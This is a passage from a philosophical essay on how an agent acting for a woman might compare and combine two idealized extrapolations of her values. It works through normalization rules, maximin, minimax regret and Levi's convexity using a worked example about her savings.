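The agent can make its limits independent of scale by allowing any rescaling before it takes them. It then adds *z* regardless of the scale it started with. But unlike every admissible extrapolation, *z* gives no weight to comfort. If the standard of idealization requires at least some concern for comfort, the agent should leave *z* out. Convexity permits this, because a convex set need not be closed.

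### Rules that compare the functions directly

Adding mixtures does not affect maximin or minimax regret, but changing the scale can. On the original scale with *c* at 0.6, both rules select the school.

If the agent adds 1 to every value of *v*, the family's lowest utility rises from 0 to 1, while global health's stays at 0 and the school's at 0.6, so maximin now chooses the family. If the agent instead multiplies *v* by ten, the largest losses are 10 for the family, 1 for global health and 4 for the school, so minimax regret chooses global health.

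The table compares these results with those of rules that use mixtures, for *c* = 0.6. A is the family, B is global health and C is the school.

| Rule | Original scale | 1 added to *v* | *v* multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility with all mixtures | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Best under the equal-weight mixture | C | C | **B** |
| Maximin | C | **A** | C |
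| Minimax regret | C | C | **B** |

Minimax regret and the equal-weight mixture need a common unit but not a common zero. Maximin generally needs both. Multiplying *v* by ten doesn't change the maximin choice in this example only because the family and global health each have a lowest utility of 0, which stays 0 when the unit changes.

Infrafunctions, which value a lottery by its lowest expected utility, have the same weakness. When *c* is 0.4, the best lottery on the original scale is a fair coin toss between the family and global health. If the agent multiplies *v* by nine, the best lottery gives the family a 90% chance. If it instead adds 1 to *v*, the best choice is to endow the family for certain.

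*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) classifies rules for combining different people's utilities by the comparisons they require. Weighted sums require comparing gains and losses ("she gains more from this than he loses"), while maximin requires comparing levels ("she is worse off here than he is there"). Roberts reports 1970s theorems showing that, under conditions adapted from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, weighted sums are the only rules available if gains and losses are comparable but levels are not.

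Minimax regret also uses only gains and losses, but it is not a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't apply to it because one of the conditions requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the utilities of those two. Regret also depends on the other available options, which is why having global health as an option could change the choice between the family and the school.

### A rough idea of the scale

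The agent may know something about the scale without knowing it exactly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, complained that economists had treated different people's welfare either as fully comparable or as not comparable at all. He developed a continuum of assumptions between these two extremes.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of Nero and the burning of Rome. We can accept that Nero gained less from the fire than the other Romans together lost, even if we can't put everyone's utilities on one exact scale. Suppose 500,000 Romans lost one unit each and Nero gained ten. Nero still gained less than they lost unless each of his units is worth at least 50,000 of theirs.

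Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes Sen's model as a weighted sum in which the weights are known only to lie in a convex cone. One option ranks above another if it does better under every set of weights in the cone. This settles more comparisons than unanimity among the people would, but it may leave others open.

For the savings, suppose the agent wants to weigh *u* and *v* equally but knows only that a unit of *v*, as written in the table, is worth between *k₁* and *k₂* units of *u*. It must then consider every mixture whose original weight on *u* is between

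*1/(1 + k₂)* and *1/(1 + k₁)*.

If a unit of *v* is worth between half a unit and two units of *u*, the weights run from 1/3 to 2/3. If the agent knows the exact value, only one mixture is left. If *k* could be any positive number, the agent must consider every weight strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that is committed to equal weights but knows nothing about the scale therefore arrives at Levi's convex hull, except for *u* and *v* themselves.

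Uncertainty about the weights widens the range further. If *k* is between 0.5 and 2 and the agent also allows weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the original weights run from 0.25 to 0.75.

How much the agent needs to know depends on the options. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, showed that, under certain assumptions, one can work out the least amount of comparison between people needed to rank any two given options. The calculation is short for the savings. With equal weights, the school beats the family if *c + kc* is more than 1, and it beats global health if *c + kc* is more than *k*. So it beats both when *k* is between

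*(1 − c)/c* and *c/(1 − c)*.

| Value of *c* | Values of *k* for which the school is best |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 to 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 to 99 |

At 0.99, Levi's example of an excellent compromise, the agent can found the school with almost no idea of the scale, but at 0.6 it needs a fairly good idea of it. This fits Sen's remark that limited comparability is quite often enough for a decision.

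Sen was writing about different people, but two extrapolations of one woman may be easier to compare. Pivato points out that someone who decides whether to get an education, undergo therapy or take an addictive drug is choosing among possible future selves with different tastes. People make such choices all the time, and Pivato takes this as evidence that they can compare those selves at least roughly.

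Pivato also considers a model in which people make accurate comparisons only with minds similar to their own, and shows how to join these local comparisons into a global system if they are consistent with one another. This suggests that the agent could compare *u* with *v* through a chain of small changes, from *u* back to the woman's present mind, where both extrapolations start, and then forward to *v*. Errors would accumulate, however. If each link fixed the unit to within 5% and there were ten links on each side, the estimate of *k* could be wrong by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. An estimate of 1 would then be accurate enough to choose the school when *c* is 0.75, but not when it is 0.6.

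The chain may still not measure the right thing. Comparisons between future selves are often about how happy or well off each would be, but *u* and *v* measure how much the woman would value uses of money that mostly benefit others. She might be happier after years of work abroad without caring more about global health than her other self cares about the family.

### Extrapolations that are themselves undecided

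A common scale is even less decisive if the extrapolations leave some comparisons open. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, give each individual a set of utility functions and ask which set should represent society. They impose two main conditions. First, if every function of every individual ranks one option at least as high as another, every function of society must do so too. Second, society's utilities for any two options must depend only on the individuals' utilities for those two.

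They prove that if there are at least three possible outcomes, any rule that satisfies both conditions uses a fixed set of weightings. Apart from possible added constants, society's set contains every weighted sum formed by taking one of these weightings and one function from each individual's set.

The individuals could also be *u* and *v*. A rule with only one weighting would then give a single mixture, and a rule with every weighting would give the convex hull. A rule with some of the weightings would give a range of mixtures, as a rough idea of the scale does. In an earlier version with the same title, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2010) attribute the convex hull to a planner who would rather leave society undecided than compare one person's utility with another's.

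Using fewer weightings reduces indecision, but even a single weighting cannot remove indecision already present in an individual. Suppose that *v* gives the school 0.6, while the version of the woman described by *u* is undecided among values from 0.2 to 0.8. On an agreed scale with equal weights, the school is worth between 0.4 and 0.7, and the family and global health are worth 0.5 each, so the agent still doesn't know whether the school is best. If that version of her narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 0.8, the school would be worth at least 0.55 and would come first.

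Danan and colleagues suggest that society might escape this result by using a criterion such as maximin. But the agent would then need a common zero as well as a common unit.

Their theorem does not help decide whether the set should be convex, because they assume that every individual's set and society's set are convex. This assumption can also be questioned for a range of scales. Suppose the agent has two plausible rules for fixing the scale, one of which sets *k* to 1 and the other to 9. With equal weights, it gets two mixtures, whose original weights on *u* are 0.5 and 0.1. Admitting every mixture between them means accepting every value of *k* from 1 to 9, including values such as 4 that neither rule supports. Someone who denies that *u* and *v* may be averaged merely because both are admissible could object to this for the same reason. With *c* at 0.6, the objection does not affect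 the choice, because one of the two mixtures already favours the school and the other global health, and no mixture between them favours the family.

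## Choosing a common scale when one is needed

An agent that settles on one mixture, or that uses maximin or minimax regret, has to decide how much a unit of *u* is worth in units of *v*. Philosophers have proposed solutions to nearly the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Some solutions use only the shape of each function, such as the gap between its highest and lowest values. Others use which things the functions assign value to, or what the person would choose.

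### Four uses of the savings

Suppose that the school is no longer available and the agent has these four options. (The letters apply to this case only.)

| | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| A: endow the family | 1 | 0 |
| B: fund global health, with a small gift to the family | 0.1 | 1 |
| C: fund global health only | 0 | 1 |
| D: let the money pass to the state | 0 | 0 |

The agent wants to give *u* and *v* equal weight. B is at least as good as C and D under both functions, so the choice is between A and B. Choosing A over B gains 0.9 under *u* and loses 1 under *v*. So A is better exactly when a unit of *u* is worth more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, units of *v*.

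Normalizations that rely on shape divide each function by a measure of its spread. If the spread of *u* is *s(u)*, the scaled function is *u(x)/s(u)*, and a unit of *u* is worth *s(v)/s(u)* units of *v*. Writing *ū* for the average value of *u* over the options, the main candidates for *s(u)* are:

- the range, *max u − min u*
- best minus mean, *max u − ū*
- mean minus worst, *ū − min u*
- the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of *(u(x) − ū)²*
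- the mean difference, which is the average gap between two options.

Equalizing the standard deviation is the same as equalizing its square, the variance. Here the standard deviation is about 0.42 for *u* and 0.5 for *v*, so a unit of *u* is worth about 1.19 units of *v*, which is enough for A to win.

Now suppose the agent discovers it could hold the family's endowment at either of two identical banks, which turns A into two options. The table shows what a unit of *u* is worth in units of *v* before and after the discovery.

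| What the rule equalizes | Four options | Choice | With A duplicated | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | B | 1.00 | B |
| Variance | 1.19 | A | 1.03 | **B** |
| Best minus mean | 0.69 | B | 1.03 | B |
| Mean minus worst | 1.82 | A | 0.95 | **B** |
| Mean difference | 1.29 | A | 1.00 | **B** |

### Equal range

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 giving all moral theories the same maximum and minimum in any given decision. Relative utilitarianism, a theory of social choice, similarly scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up.

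The equal range rule is simple and treats a function and its opposite alike. Duplicating an option doesn't affect the scaling, since a copy cannot change the highest or lowest value. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong compares these rules and calls equal range the dumbest of them, but finds that it has the best formal properties.

Equal range uses only a function's two extreme values, which may reveal little about the function. Suppose a fifth option, funding a tobacco company in poor countries, is worth 0 under *u* and −1 under *v*. Nobody would choose it, but it doubles the range of *v*, so a unit of *u* is now worth two units of *v*, and the choice under equal range changes from B to A.

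Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give a more dramatic case in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory on which lying is simply wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, the lie is as bad under the absolutist theory as the worst outcome is under utilitarianism. If her family has four members and each life saved counts as one happy life, saving them is worth about one five-billionth of the utilitarian range. She must therefore tell the truth unless her confidence in the absolutist theory is below about one in five billion.

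The same thing could happen in an extrapolation. One version of the woman might care only whether the money stays in the family, so every option is worth either 0 or 1 to her. If another version makes many fine distinctions, most decisions will involve only a small part of that version's range but the whole range of the first.

### Best minus mean

Armstrong finds the best-minus-mean scale the most appealing. The mean is the utility an agent would expect from acting at random, and the maximum is the utility it would get by acting perfectly. The job of an agent with one utility function is to move from the mean to the maximum. The worst outcome plays no part in this, and Armstrong worries that a scale that depends on it invites extortion.

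But the best-minus-mean scale treats a utility function and its inverse differently. A person whose only concern is to avoid a particular disaster might value nine of ten options at 1 and the other at 0, which makes best minus mean 0.1. For a person who wants only one particular triumph, one option might be worth 1 and the other nine 0, which makes it 0.9. After normalization, the gap between the best and worst options is nine times as large for the first person as for the second. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the scale for this reason, and they reject mean-minus-worst because it has the opposite bias.

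The same bias appears in the four-option case. Under *u*, one option is excellent and the rest are poor, so the average is far below the best and the scale shrinks *u*. It seems hard to justify penalizing the woman's family because the agent has found only one good way to help them. Someone who thinks the agent's task is to improve on random choice does have a reason for the asymmetry. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, however, start from the idea that a scale should be even-handed.

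### Equal variance and equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want functions that deserve equal credence to have "equal say", meaning equal influence over decisions. They make this precise in two ways.

In their first argument, each function is a point in space whose coordinates are its values for the options. In the four-option case, *u* is the point (1, 0.1, 0, 0). A function that is indifferent between all options has the same number in every place, such as (0, 0, 0, 0) or (5, 5, 5, 5), and these points form a line. A function on that line has no effect on any decision, so we can measure a function's say by its distance from the line. The nearest point to *u* has the average value *ū* in every place, which makes the distance

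*√[(1 − ū)² + (0.1 − ū)² + (0 − ū)² + (0 − ū)²] ≈ 0.84*.

For *v* the distance is 1. With *n* options the distance is always √*n* times the standard deviation, so equal distance means equal variance.

This result depends on using straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports equal range. If it is the sum of the differences across coordinates, the argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median option, which picks A in the four-option case. According to the paper, straight-line distance is not obviously correct here, though it has the advantage of treating every direction alike.

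The second argument uses an idea from voting theory. Suppose we know nothing about the other functions and add a tiny amount of credence in *u*. The chance that this reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap between them under *u*, and if it does, the gain under *u* equals that gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared gap, which averages twice the variance across pairs of options. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, we get the mean difference instead of the variance. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses equal variance under the name "variance voting".

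The second argument seems stronger to me because it makes sense to include the size of the gain. But the savings agent is not in the position that argument describes, because the agent knows both functions and the menu. With four options, equal variance gives *u* its highest possible value and *v* no gain.

One can also question whether functions should have equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, and that if a decision matters little according to a theory, perhaps we should represent it that way. They reply that equal say can still be useful. It stops a theory with enormous stakes from determining every decision even when we have very little credence in it, and it provides a scale if there is no fact about how the theories compare. The second use fits the savings agent best, but if there is a fact about how much more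 one version of the woman cares, equal say would hide it.

### Counting the options

Under equal variance, the chosen option changes when the agent duplicates A, because the copy increases the spread of *u* and slightly reduces that of *v*. Adding an identical account at another bank should not change whether the money goes to the family.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deal with this by using a *measure* over all possible options, which assigns each a share of the total weight. If the two copies of A split the weight that A had alone, the standard deviations return to 0.42 and 0.5, and A again ranks first. They favour using the decision maker's fundamental prior as the measure, meaning her credences before she has any evidence. A scale based on her current credences would change as she learned and made decisions.

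This removes the arbitrary effect of copies, but the agent must now justify the weights. Suppose A has weight *q* and the other three options share the rest equally. Under equal variance, the agent then chooses A if *q* is below about 31% and B if it is higher. I find it hard to see how the agent could find evidence that the woman's fundamental prior for endowing her family is 28% rather than 34%. The paper concedes that people will often be unable to apply the method. It aims to specify which act is correct and leaves open what procedure people should follow.

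Another proposal, from a commenter on Armstrong's post, is to weight each option by the probability that it is the favourite of a randomly picked function. Suppose the favourite is A for *u* and B for *v*, with *v*'s tie between B and C settled in favour of B. A and B then have half the weight each, and duplicating A makes no difference. But best-minus-mean and equal variance now both rate A and B equally. They will do so whenever there are two equally likely functions with one favourite each, because the scale then depends only on the gap between the two favourites. The scale helps the agent judge a compromise such as the school, but not choose between the favourites.

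Armstrong also objects that irrelevant information can change the weights that equal variance assigns. Suppose an agent will face one of two equally likely situations. Its actions affect only *u* in the first and only *v* in the second, and it will know which situation it is in before acting. It chooses a policy, which states what to do in each situation, and measures variance over all policies. Now suppose that in the second situation it will also see whether a distant star looks red or blue, with equal chances. The colour affects neither *u* nor *v*, but there are now policies that act differently under each colour. In some of these, an action that is good for *v* under one colour is offset by a bad one under the other, so the variance of *v* halves and its weight relative to *u* rises by about 41%.

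The version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer avoids this objection because it takes the variance within each decision and then averages over the decisions the person might face. If the variance under *v* is *V* in the second situation, that situation contributes *V*/2 before we mention the star and *V*/4 + *V*/4 afterwards.

They call this version *broad*, because one scale covers all decisions. Lockhart's rule is *narrow*, since it sets a new scale for each decision. A narrow rule is easier to apply, but it has a serious defect. When there are only two options, every function's spread depends on the one gap between them, so every function gets the same stake and the agent follows the majority. Suppose three equally weighted extrapolations rank the family, global health and the school in these orders:

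- family, global health, school
- global health, school, family
- school, family, global health.

Two of the three prefer the family to global health, two prefer global health to the school, and two prefer the school to the family. The agent's choices would therefore form a cycle.

An agent that follows a narrow rule could also make a series of choices that together produce a loss under every extrapolation. Suppose it faces three offers, each of which gains 1 under two of the three extrapolations and loses 10 under the other, which is different each time. A narrow rule accepts all three, for a total of 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 under every extrapolation. A broad rule can refuse them because it can treat a decision as mattering more under one function than under another.

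### Matching the functions where they agree

All these rules misrepresent a version of the woman who, after long reflection, has become detached and cares only slightly about anything. They scale up her weak preferences until they are as strong as anybody else's. Hedden makes this objection in *Does MITE Make Right?* about moral theories on which no act is much better than any other. (MITE is Hedden's abbreviation for maximizing expected value across theories.) To represent the detached woman correctly, we need to know what the numbers refer to.

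Hedden discusses a proposal that Andrew Sepielli made in 2009 and later gave up. The proposal is to find three outcomes that both functions rank in the same order and with the same ratio between the gaps, then give each outcome the same number under both. For example, both versions of the woman might hold that paying a neighbour's medical bill is better than mending the church roof, which is better than buying new curtains, with the first gap three times the second. Assigning 4, 1 and 0 to these outcomes under each function fixes the unit for everything else.

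The difficulty is that functions may agree about more than one set of outcomes, and matching them on different sets can give different scales. Hedden's example uses the average and total theories of welfare, which agree about worlds with one person. If that person's happiness is 10, 4 or 2, the difference in value between 10 and 4 is three times the difference between 4 and 2 on both theories. The same is true of worlds with two equally happy people at those levels. But if we match the theories on the one-person worlds, the two-person worlds are worth 10, 4 and 2 on the average theory and 20, 8 and 4 on the total theory. Matching on the two-person worlds instead would halve the unit of the total theory. Matching on very populous worlds would make that unit so small that the average theory would determine nearly every real decision.

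The agent may still be able to set a rough common scale for *u* and *v* when different areas of agreement imply different scales. If one area makes a unit of *v* worth one unit of *u* and another makes it worth two, the agent can use both values as rough limits on the scale. But if the values are very different, the limits may not be useful.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests anchoring the scale differently, by giving one dollar the same value under every function. A broad basket of resources would work better for functions that are indifferent to money. Anchoring to the dollar seems natural for savings, but it has an odd consequence when the agent can divide the money between causes. Suppose two functions each favor a different cause, with diminishing returns, and the agent sets the scale by the value of the last dollar spent under each. Moving a dollar from one cause to the other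 then gains exactly as much as it loses, so the agent has no reason to change whatever division it started with.

### What two extrapolations share

Two extrapolations of one person should be easier to compare than two moral theories. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, hopes to compare theories only within classes that share principles strong enough to provide a basis for comparison. Two versions of the woman share much more, because they both started as her. She already dislikes back pain and likes her garden. If neither course of reflection changed that, the agent could set the unit by treating a week without back pain as worth the same under *u* and *v*.

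Hedden makes a similar point about different people. If two patients have the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, it is plausible to treat them as suffering about equally. Hedden doubts that there are similar grounds for comparing moral theories. Two extrapolations of one woman share a body and a past as well as a species, so the case for comparing them seems even stronger than for the two patients, at least when it comes to her own comfort.

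The anchor has a weakness, though. Let *p* stand for the woman's ordinary concerns, such as her back and her garden, and *h* for the good done by global health. Suppose that years of work abroad leave her with the function

*p + 10h*.

Dividing by ten gives *0.1p + h*, which represents the same preferences. The first formula suggests that she came to care ten times as much about strangers, while the second suggests that she came to care a tenth as much about everything else. The agent assumes the first change if it matches on *p* and the second if it matches on *h*. Matching on *h* would also give this version of her a tenth of the weight that matching on *p* would.

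We can't tell from her preferences which story is true, but we might be able to tell from the history of the change. The first story is more plausible if she spent the years meeting patients and coming to appreciate how much they suffered, and the second is more plausible if she spent them learning to let go of her attachments. A moral theory has no history of this sort, so I think extrapolations have an advantage over moral theories here. That advantage depends on the agent knowing how she got to *u* and *v*, not only what she would choose once there.

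Signs of strong feeling could also help, but they can mislead. Sepielli later suggested comparing theories by how much blame they attach to an act. Hedden objects that a theory may attach no blame because it rules out free will, however bad the act is by that theory's standards. Likewise, one version of the woman may feel less guilt about neglecting her family because reflection made her calmer about all her failures.

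### Using judgments about uncertain cases

Another way to get a scale is to start from decisions. Jacob Ross proposed that calling one theory's stakes a hundred times greater than another's is partly a claim about when it would be rational to follow each. If the stakes differ by that much, you should follow the first theory if your credence in it exceeds about 1%. Stefan Riedener developed this idea into a view he calls constructivism. As Hedden explains, Riedener proved that some choice of scales makes our judgments about what uncertain people ought to do agree with maximizing expected value, provided that those judgments and each moral theory's ranking satisfy certain axioms of decision theory.

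In the savings example, suppose someone must choose between A and C on the woman's behalf, and considers them equally good if there is a 20% chance that she would turn out like *u*. Then 0.2 units of *u* balance 0.8 units of *v*, so one unit of *u* is worth four units of *v*. On that scale, A is also better than B when she is equally likely to turn out like *u* or *v*. If the person judges B to be better, the two judgments conflict and at least one has to change.

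Hedden objects that this works backwards. We wanted a scale to help us decide what to do when we are uncertain, but we need judgments about what to do under uncertainty before we can construct it. Hedden says he has few such judgments, except in extreme cases where one theory is almost certain. He compares the situation with Harsanyi's theorem, which lets us derive weights for individuals from society's preferences but not determine what society should prefer.

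This objection is weaker for the extrapolations of one person. People who judge between moral theories want an answer that does not depend on their own wishes, but the woman's wishes about her own possible selves plausibly count for something. If the savings agent could describe *u* and *v* to her and ask how she would trade them off, her answer would be a reasonable basis for a scale. The agent cannot consult her, so it has to predict her answer. It also has to choose which version of her to predict, since a version that had reflected for longer might give a different scale.

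### Averaging over exchange rates

An agent that is unsure of the scale may be tempted to average the possible values. This can produce nonsense. Suppose that a unit of *v* is worth either 4 units of *u* or 1/4 of a unit, with equal chances. The average is

*(4 + 1/4)/2 = 2.125*,

so *v* seems to outweigh *u*. But a unit of *u* is worth either 1/4 of a unit of *v* or 4 units, and the average of these is also 2.125, so *u* seems to outweigh *v*. In the four-option case, the agent picks B if it does the sum in units of *u* and A if it does it in units of *v*.

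The error can occur when the agent is unsure which normalization to use. In the four-option case, best-minus-mean makes a unit of *u* worth 0.69 units of *v*, and mean-minus-worst makes it worth 1.82. These rates average 1.25, which is above 1.11, so A wins. If the rates are inverted before averaging, a unit of *v* is worth 1.45 or 0.55 units of *u*. These average exactly 1, so B wins.

An average needs a unit whose value stays the same in all the cases. If the agent works in units of *u*, it assumes that *u* matters equally whichever exchange rate is correct and that only the importance of *v* is in doubt. If it works in units of *v*, it assumes the reverse. Either assumption could be right. For example, suppose the agent knows that a unit of *u* is worth one week without back pain, but is unsure whether a unit of *v* is worth four weeks or a quarter of a week. Then the calculation in units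 of *u* is correct, provided a week without back pain has a fixed value.

Without an anchor, the agent could use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two rates. This gives √(4 × 1/4) = 1 in either unit. Or it could rescale the functions so that their units add up to one in each case, and then average. This also makes the two units equal when the chances are even, but the methods give different results when the chances are uneven. If the chance that a unit of *v* is worth 4 units of *u* rises to 3/4, a unit of *v* is worth 2 units of *u* under the geometric mean (now weighted by the chances) and 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, under the second method. I know of no strong reason to prefer either.

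It may be better for the agent to admit every mixture that the uncertainty allows than to average them. Here, that means weights on *u* from 1/5 to 4/5. A is best when the weight is above about 0.53 and B when it is below, so both are E-admissible, and the agent can see that its information about the scale does not decide between them.

### Doing without comparisons

Hedden thinks we can't compare moral theories in a principled way unless we begin with judgments about what uncertain people should do. He tentatively suggests that we don't need such comparisons, because what you ought to do doesn't depend, in any important sense, on your uncertainty about fundamental moral facts. This suggestion doesn't help the savings agent. The woman's values may be unsettled even if nobody is ignorant of any moral fact, and the agent still has to decide where to put the money.

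Jennifer Rose Carr's 2020 article on normative uncertainty without theories tried to avoid the comparison in a different way. Carr spreads a person's credence over a particular type of normative hypothesis that falls short of a whole theory, so there are no theories to compare. For the savings, this would presumably mean asking directly how much better it is to endow the family than to fund global health, without first constructing *u* and *v*. In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, Aboodi replies that the comparisons still need a justification, because the problem is not specific to theories. If one hypothesis makes the family better by 3 and another makes global health better by 2, something must make the 3 and the 2 comparable. Aboodi nevertheless thinks that people can use Carr's method in practice. In a later paper, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*,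 Carr calls comparing different theories' values the "easy problem".

If the sceptics are right, the agent can still use the unanimity test, maximality, and E-admissibility with every mixture or with none. In the four-option case these rule out D and keep C only because it ties with B under *v*. Setting C aside leaves A and B, and the agent may pick either.

When one extrapolation is more likely than the other, the agent could follow the more likely one. Philosophers call the equivalent view about moral theories My Favourite Theory. Hedden objects that on this view you would choose an act even if you were 51% confident that it was slightly better than the alternative and 49% confident that it was monstrous. A thorough sceptic can answer that "slightly" and "monstrous" are comparisons across theories, and she rejects such comparisons. She may find it hard to maintain this position in practice,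 and My Favourite Theory gives no guidance when the two extrapolations are equally likely.

The agent could also bargain on behalf of the two functions. Armstrong's post mentions the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It starts from a default and picks the option that maximizes the product of the two gains over it. If D is the default, the products are 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, so the agent chooses B. If it can use lotteries, one that gives A a probability of *x* and B otherwise has the product

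*(0.1 + 0.9x)(1 − x)*,

which is highest when *x* is 4/9. Multiplying *v* by ten multiplies every product by ten and changes neither answer, so the agent gets a definite recommendation without a common scale.

It needs a default instead, and the result depends heavily on which default it uses. If the money would go to global health unless the agent stepped in, any move toward A would be a loss under *v*, and the family could get no more than the small gift in B.

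## Extrapolations that differ in beliefs as well as values

The two versions of the woman could disagree about what will happen as well as about what matters. Years among her relatives would give her different evidence from years abroad, and perhaps different habits of weighing it. The savings table leaves out this possibility, because it lists what each use of the money is worth to each version as if both expected the same results.

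Some idealizations rule out differences in belief. Yudkowsky's extrapolator knows that the diamond is in box B and gives every version of Fred that fact. But no extrapolator can supply facts that nobody knows yet, such as who will win next year's election, and a standard that requires only ten more years of learning lets the versions disagree about many other facts.

Two versions of one person may still disagree less than two strangers would. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same probabilities must still agree if their current probabilities are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on). The two versions start from one mind, so if their probabilities became common knowledge, any disagreement due only to different evidence should disappear. Disagreement could remain if reflection had changed how the woman weighs evidence.

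When the extrapolations still differ in beliefs, each one is a pair of a probability function and a utility function. The agent scores an option by its expected utility under each pair.

### Why two pairs have no compromise

Suppose the agent can make the use of the savings depend on whether a foreign president wins re-election, and the election result has no effect on how much good the money does. One version of the woman, the *family version*, gives a win a probability of 0.8 and cares only about endowing the family. The other, the *health version*, gives a win a probability of 0.2 and cares only about global health. Each assigns a utility of 1 to its own cause getting the money, and 0 to the other cause getting it or the money being lost.

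In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that such pairs have no compromise, since the only pairs that respect every strict preference the two share are the original two. The theorem assumes that the two pairs differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and that the value of a prize does not depend on which state of the world occurs. The two must also agree in strictly preferring some prize, or some lottery over prizes, to another. Both versions here meet this last condition because they prefer a coin toss between the two causes to losing the money.

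The numbers show why. By Harsanyi's theorem, anything that respects the shared preferences must be a mixture of the two expected utilities. The even mixture gives each result of the election these contributions:

| | President wins | President loses |
|---|---|---|
| Family gets the money | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Global health gets the money | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Money is lost | 0 | 0 |

The top left entry, for example, is half of 0.8 × 1. The mixture prefers the family if the president wins and global health if the president loses. No single pair has this pattern, because its utility function ranks the two causes the same way in both columns, and its probabilities only scale each column.

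Uneven weights don't help. If the family version has weight *a*, the value of the family divided by the value of global health is 4*a*/(1 − *a*) after a win and *a*/(4(1 − *a*)) after a loss. The first ratio is always sixteen times the second, but with a single pair they would have to be equal.

This result depends on the possibility of losing the money. Without it, the two versions would have exactly opposite values, and the theorem would not apply. A pair that valued only the family and assigned a win a probability of 0.875 would then respect everything the two versions agree on, even though that probability is higher than either version's.

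If the value of a prize can depend on who wins, the even mixture becomes a probability-utility pair that gives each result a probability of 1/2 and values the family at 0.8 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. But neither version thinks the election affects how much the family matters. When Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish returned to this idea in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, they found that a compromise still exists only under very restrictive conditions, as long as each party's probabilities can be told apart from its utilities.

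Larger groups face a similar problem. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) summarizes a theorem Mongin proved in 1995 about an observer who combines many people's preferences into a single probability function and a single utility function. If the observer respects unanimous strict preferences, then under some technical conditions the observer's probabilities or utilities must be those of one individual. If the observer must also adopt any preference that someone holds and nobody opposes, no such observer is possible.

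### Mixing beliefs and values separately

Levi accepts the 1989 theorem but denies that it undermines convexity. He argues that if George and Tony disagree about values as well as probabilities, their consensus has to cover their own two points of view and also the two mixed ones, George's probabilities with Tony's values and Tony's probabilities with George's values. He calls this the Cross Product Condition. The set of permissible probability functions and the set of permissible utility functions should each be convex, and any member of one may be paired with any member of the other.

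In the savings example, this allows every probability of a win from 0.2 to 0.8 to be paired with every mixture of *u* and *v*. It excludes the even mixture in the table above, because no single pair of a probability and a utility function produces it. Levi concedes that the set of expected utility functions cannot be convex in such cases. An agent that wants convexity must therefore specify whether the set of beliefs, values or expected utilities should be convex.

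The reply depends on separating belief from value. Levi holds that a person's evidence should determine which probabilities are permissible, through a rule he calls a *confirmational commitment*. Suppose George and Tony have the same values, and every average of their probabilities is permissible. If they later came to disagree about values too, that would not change their evidence about the war, so it should not change which probabilities are permissible.

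Seidenfeld and colleagues instead take choices as basic and derive beliefs and values from them, so they have no reason to expect the two parts of a pair to be separable. Levi (1999), in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, says that his underlying disagreement with his critics is about how separable the parts are.

A later theorem gives Levi some support. According to *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) applied the unanimity requirement only to options about which the individuals' beliefs do not differ. Society's preferences must then come from an average of the individuals' probabilities and an average of their utilities. Each such combination belongs to Levi's set. So an agent that ignores agreements affected by conflicting beliefs has a reason to average beliefs and values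 separately.

One objection is that Levi's set contains pairs of beliefs and values that no extrapolation holds. In the example, no extrapolation cares only about global health and also expects the president to win. This seems harmless for an election, since a few good polls could change the health version's forecast without changing its values. But the same experience can shape both beliefs and values. Years in clinics abroad might convince the woman that the clinics work and also make her care about their patients. Perhaps no acceptable course of learning would leave her caring as much while thinking the clinics useless. If so, a standard that admits only what reflection could produce would exclude that pair.

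Levi can reply that the agent need not imagine such a woman. The agent can ask what the health version's values recommend if the family version's odds are right, and this question makes sense no matter who holds that combination of values and odds. The reply is good when the agent doubts the odds, but less convincing as a claim about which extrapolations are admissible.

The reply also assumes that beliefs can be separated from values. Levi reports an objection by Stephen Leeds that Levi's own rule for choosing depends on how one divides up the possible consequences. Suppose one version expects the savings to cure 100 patients if they go to clinics, another expects 1,000, and both care equally about each patient. The versions seem to have different values if the agent describes the outcome as "the clinics get the money", but they differ only in their beliefs if it describes the outcome as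 a number of patients cured. The finer description looks better here, because the woman cares about clinics for the sake of the patients, but the agent has to choose a description before it can recombine beliefs and values.

### How recombination can break unanimity

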